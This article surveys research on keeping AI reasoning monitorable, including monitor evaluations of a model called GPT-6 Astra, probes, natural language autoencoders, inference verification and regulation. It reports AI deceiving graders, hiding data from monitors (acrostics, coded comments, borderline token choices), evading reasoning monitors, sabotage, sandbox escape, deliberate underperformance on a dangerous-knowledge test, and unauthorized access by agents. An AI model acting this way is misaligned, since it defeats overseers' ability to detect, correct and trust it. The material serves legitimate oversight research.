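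These are good results, but the reward depends on whether the reasoning predicts what the model will do, not on whether it gives the real reason. "Saturday has the least chance of rain" predicts the answer "Saturday" even if the director's preference determined the choice. Anwar and colleagues looked for signs that the reasoning had also become more faithful. In both settings in the table, the reasoning influenced the output more after training and agreed with it more often. On the safety benchmarks, its measured influence did not grow. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* makes the more general point that monitoring is impossible if the reasoning and the output share no information, and that a monitor can still fail to extract the information they do share.

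Much of the improvement in programming also came from the model switching to honest solutions it could already produce, which is welcome but doesn't reveal hidden computation. Nobody has yet shown that the gains persist after further training or when a model is trying to evade its monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect the method to need increasing amounts of computation for agents that take many steps, because software would have to compare many alternative continuations.

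### Restricting how the model runs

After deploying a model, the provider controls how much it can compute between points where people can read its output. The mildest such restriction is OpenAI's decision not to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning. Astra can still leave its chain of thought empty, and outside researchers lose a convenient way to measure what it can do without writing out its reasoning. A provider could go further and refuse to carry out risky actions when the model hasn't written any reasoning first, but a model could satisfy that rule by writing filler.

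A provider can cap the number of loops, latent steps or denoising steps in designs with adjustable depth. Huginn and DiffusionGemma both allow this without retraining. The cap lowers accuracy on problems that need the extra steps, and it does not change what the model does in the steps that remain.

A provider can prevent chains of hidden computation from growing across conversations by keeping a model's memory in text. Redwood Research counts no extra depth when an agent summarizes its history in writing, saves written notes or sends written messages to other agents, because these all pass through readable tokens. Written notes lose information that stored activations would keep, so agents may have to repeat some work.

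Full logs let a provider run any check later. For an ordinary transformer, the provider needs to store only the tokens, the exact version of the model and its settings, because it can recompute the activations from them. This takes much less storage than saving the activations for every conversation. Recomputing works less well for designs that carry extra state between steps, and it is impossible for services that store no data.

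### What monitors of GPT-6 Astra caught

Logs reveal misbehaviour only if someone reads them, and providers mostly use other models to do so. OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader. One saw the chain of thought, another saw actions and final replies, and a third saw everything. OpenAI scored them with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases cleared)

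A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for this measure and most of OpenAI's test data, so others can repeat many of the tests on their own models.

When OpenAI did not ask the models to hide anything, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, as *Monitoring Monitorability* had found for earlier models. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning and from everything together, but easier to monitor from its actions alone, partly because it hid information badly. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, which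 the monitor caught.

The difference in reasoning was especially clear when OpenAI ran both models at medium effort, because Astra wrote far less than Sol and left more chains of thought empty or nearly empty. When a chain of thought is empty, a monitor that reads only the reasoning has nothing to judge, and a monitor that sees everything has to rely on the model's actions. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to reveal what it is hiding. When OpenAI told Astra to escape from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without being noticed, Astra hid the escape best at low effort, while at higher effort it tended to mention the escape in its reasoning by accident.

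Astra can also shorten its reasoning when told that a monitor is reading it. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers added a message saying that such a monitor was reading the reasoning, without asking Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort had no chain of thought at all.

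OpenAI's adversarial tests show how much depends on whether the misbehaviour leaves a visible action:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor of the reasoning | Monitor of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems during a coding job | Astra evaded it far more often than Sol did | Astra almost never evaded it |
| Secretly escape a sandbox during a coding job | Astra evaded it, especially at low effort | Astra never evaded it |
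| Attack a planted target, knowing that its reasoning was monitored | It missed a substantial share | It caught every attack |
| Do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this | It caught less than 11% | It caught almost none |

In the last test, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so seeing it does not help a monitor much. The monitor used for everything in that row was the first stage of OpenAI's general system, not one built for the purpose, but OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such deliberate underperformance reliably. This matters because companies use tests of dangerous knowledge to decide which safeguards a model needs.

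Visible actions don't guarantee detection either. In one sabotage test, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test alongside its real work. A specialized monitor that had the whole record did not rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

OpenAI now monitors all customer work in which Astra uses tools, and it says this monitoring takes significant computing power. Outsiders have access to much less information. AISI planned to use reasoning summaries to monitor Astra in cybersecurity tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated attacks.

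### Probes

When the text and the actions contain no evidence, a provider can look for it in the activations. The cheapest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To build a probe for unsafe replies, researchers collect activations from cases that ended safely and cases that ended unsafely, then adjust w and b until the score separates the two groups. Running the probe takes one multiplication per activation, so a provider could apply it to every token a model produces.

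Anwar and colleagues used such probes on the same three safety benchmarks. Before monitorability training, the probes predicted unsafe replies with a balanced accuracy of 68.5–74.1%, compared with 63.8–68.1% for the better of two monitors that read the same partial reasoning. Monitorability training also improved the probes by three to nine points, so work on readable text and on activations can support each other.

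A probe with about 70% accuracy would still produce many false alarms and missed cases in a service with millions of users. A probe finds only what its builders thought to look for and could label. It may respond to something that accompanies the behaviour, such as the topic of the question, and it can miss information that no weighted sum of activations reveals. If a company trained a model to get low scores from a probe, the model might learn to evade the probe, as models have learned to evade monitors of their reasoning.

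### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no list of behaviours to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations as ĥ. Training minimizes the average of

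‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The idea is that a description containing enough information to rebuild the activations should tell a reader what they represent. The objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

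The researchers used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized safety tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and had another model search the descriptions for signs of recognition. It found signs in two ordinary programming sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its text. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected what Claude had recognized.

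In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying that it had not. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had no evidence of that motive.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. A verbalizer might name a chronicle that a passage about Korean history never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers found this by checking claims about the text a model was reading. Claims about a model's intentions are harder to check, and the verbalizer is itself a language model that may infer things the activations do not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as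 hypotheses and test them by other means, such as changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

The choice of layer can determine what the method finds. The team also studied a model from earlier research that was trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Descriptions from near the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not connect them with reward models. Even a correct description covers only one position and one layer. It may reveal that the model is thinking about a grader, but not the steps that led to its decision.

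The computation that autoencoders require also limits their use. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so writing one for every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A provider could run probes all the time and use autoencoders only for cases that look suspicious.

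### Recomputing the output

A provider or auditor can also check that a text came from the declared model by running the model again, which is called inference verification. Software generates the random choices in sampling from a number called the seed, so a second run can repeat those choices if the seed was recorded.

Suppose a model gives "408" a probability of 0.7 and "418" a probability of 0.3. The software uses a seed to draw a number between 0 and 1, and picks "408" if the number is below 0.7. An auditor who has the parameters, the earlier text and the seed can repeat both steps. If the seed gives 0.52, the token must be "408". If the log contained "418" instead, the auditor would know that something else had influenced the choice, such as a different model or an intruder using word choices to smuggle data out of the company.

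The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The auditor's copy might give "408" a probability of 0.6999, so if the seed gives 0.69995, the auditor can't be sure which token the model should have chosen. An intruder could hide data in such borderline cases. If one token in 100 is borderline between two options, a reply of 1,000 tokens can carry about 10 hidden bits, compared with 1,000 bits if the intruder could choose freely between two options at every token.

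Verification can also expose undisclosed computation. If a long reply follows exactly from the prompt, the visible text and the declared parameters, the model did not need extra reasoning tokens or latent steps to produce it. Testers of Astra had to trust OpenAI's count of zero reasoning tokens, which such a check could test. It would require access to the parameters or a trusted party that has them. The check would take a moderate amount of computation, because a transformer can process a finished text in parallel and an auditor can check a random sample of replies.

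An auditor who reruns a forward pass gets the same activations but no explanation of them. If the model planned something without writing it down, the rerun would repeat that planning. If the model itself encoded a message in a shopping list, the auditor would get the same list and confirm that the model produced it. Verification therefore limits what others can hide in a model's text, but it can't show what the model computed.

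### Pledges, reports and legal duties

Most of these measures depend on the provider's willingness to use them. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI calls preserving it "a core goal of the research program", and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe it as central to the company's safety cases, its arguments that its systems are safe enough. This goal does not commit OpenAI to holding back a model whose monitorability falls below a set level.

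Reporting would at least let outsiders check whether companies are keeping their commitments. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to models' reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much access to the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covers all four.

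The position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, part of this reporting already goes to the AI Office, which oversees such models. A regulator can compare reports from several companies, but the reports help users and independent researchers only if someone publishes them. Developers also have to report a decline in monitorability, which is a much weaker duty than having to prevent one.

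In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own computers. After such an attack, investigators need to find out what the agents were trying to do and whether the company could have stopped them, and written reasoning is some of the best evidence they have. Competition strengthens the case for a law that binds all companies, because a company that gives up an efficient but opaque design on its own may lose customers to one that adopts it.

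Deciding what the law should require is difficult. A limit on depth is precise, but a company could meet it and still train a model to write uninformative reasoning. A minimum score on monitorability tests is closer to the goal, but a model might learn to manipulate the tests. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this on one of its programming tests. When asked, Astra could make itself harder to monitor but not easier, so it could not have faked a passing score on that test.

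A minimum score could also limit capability. OpenAI's research suggests that better pretraining makes models less dependent on written reasoning, so a company might be unable to release a more capable model without breaking the rule. O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability".
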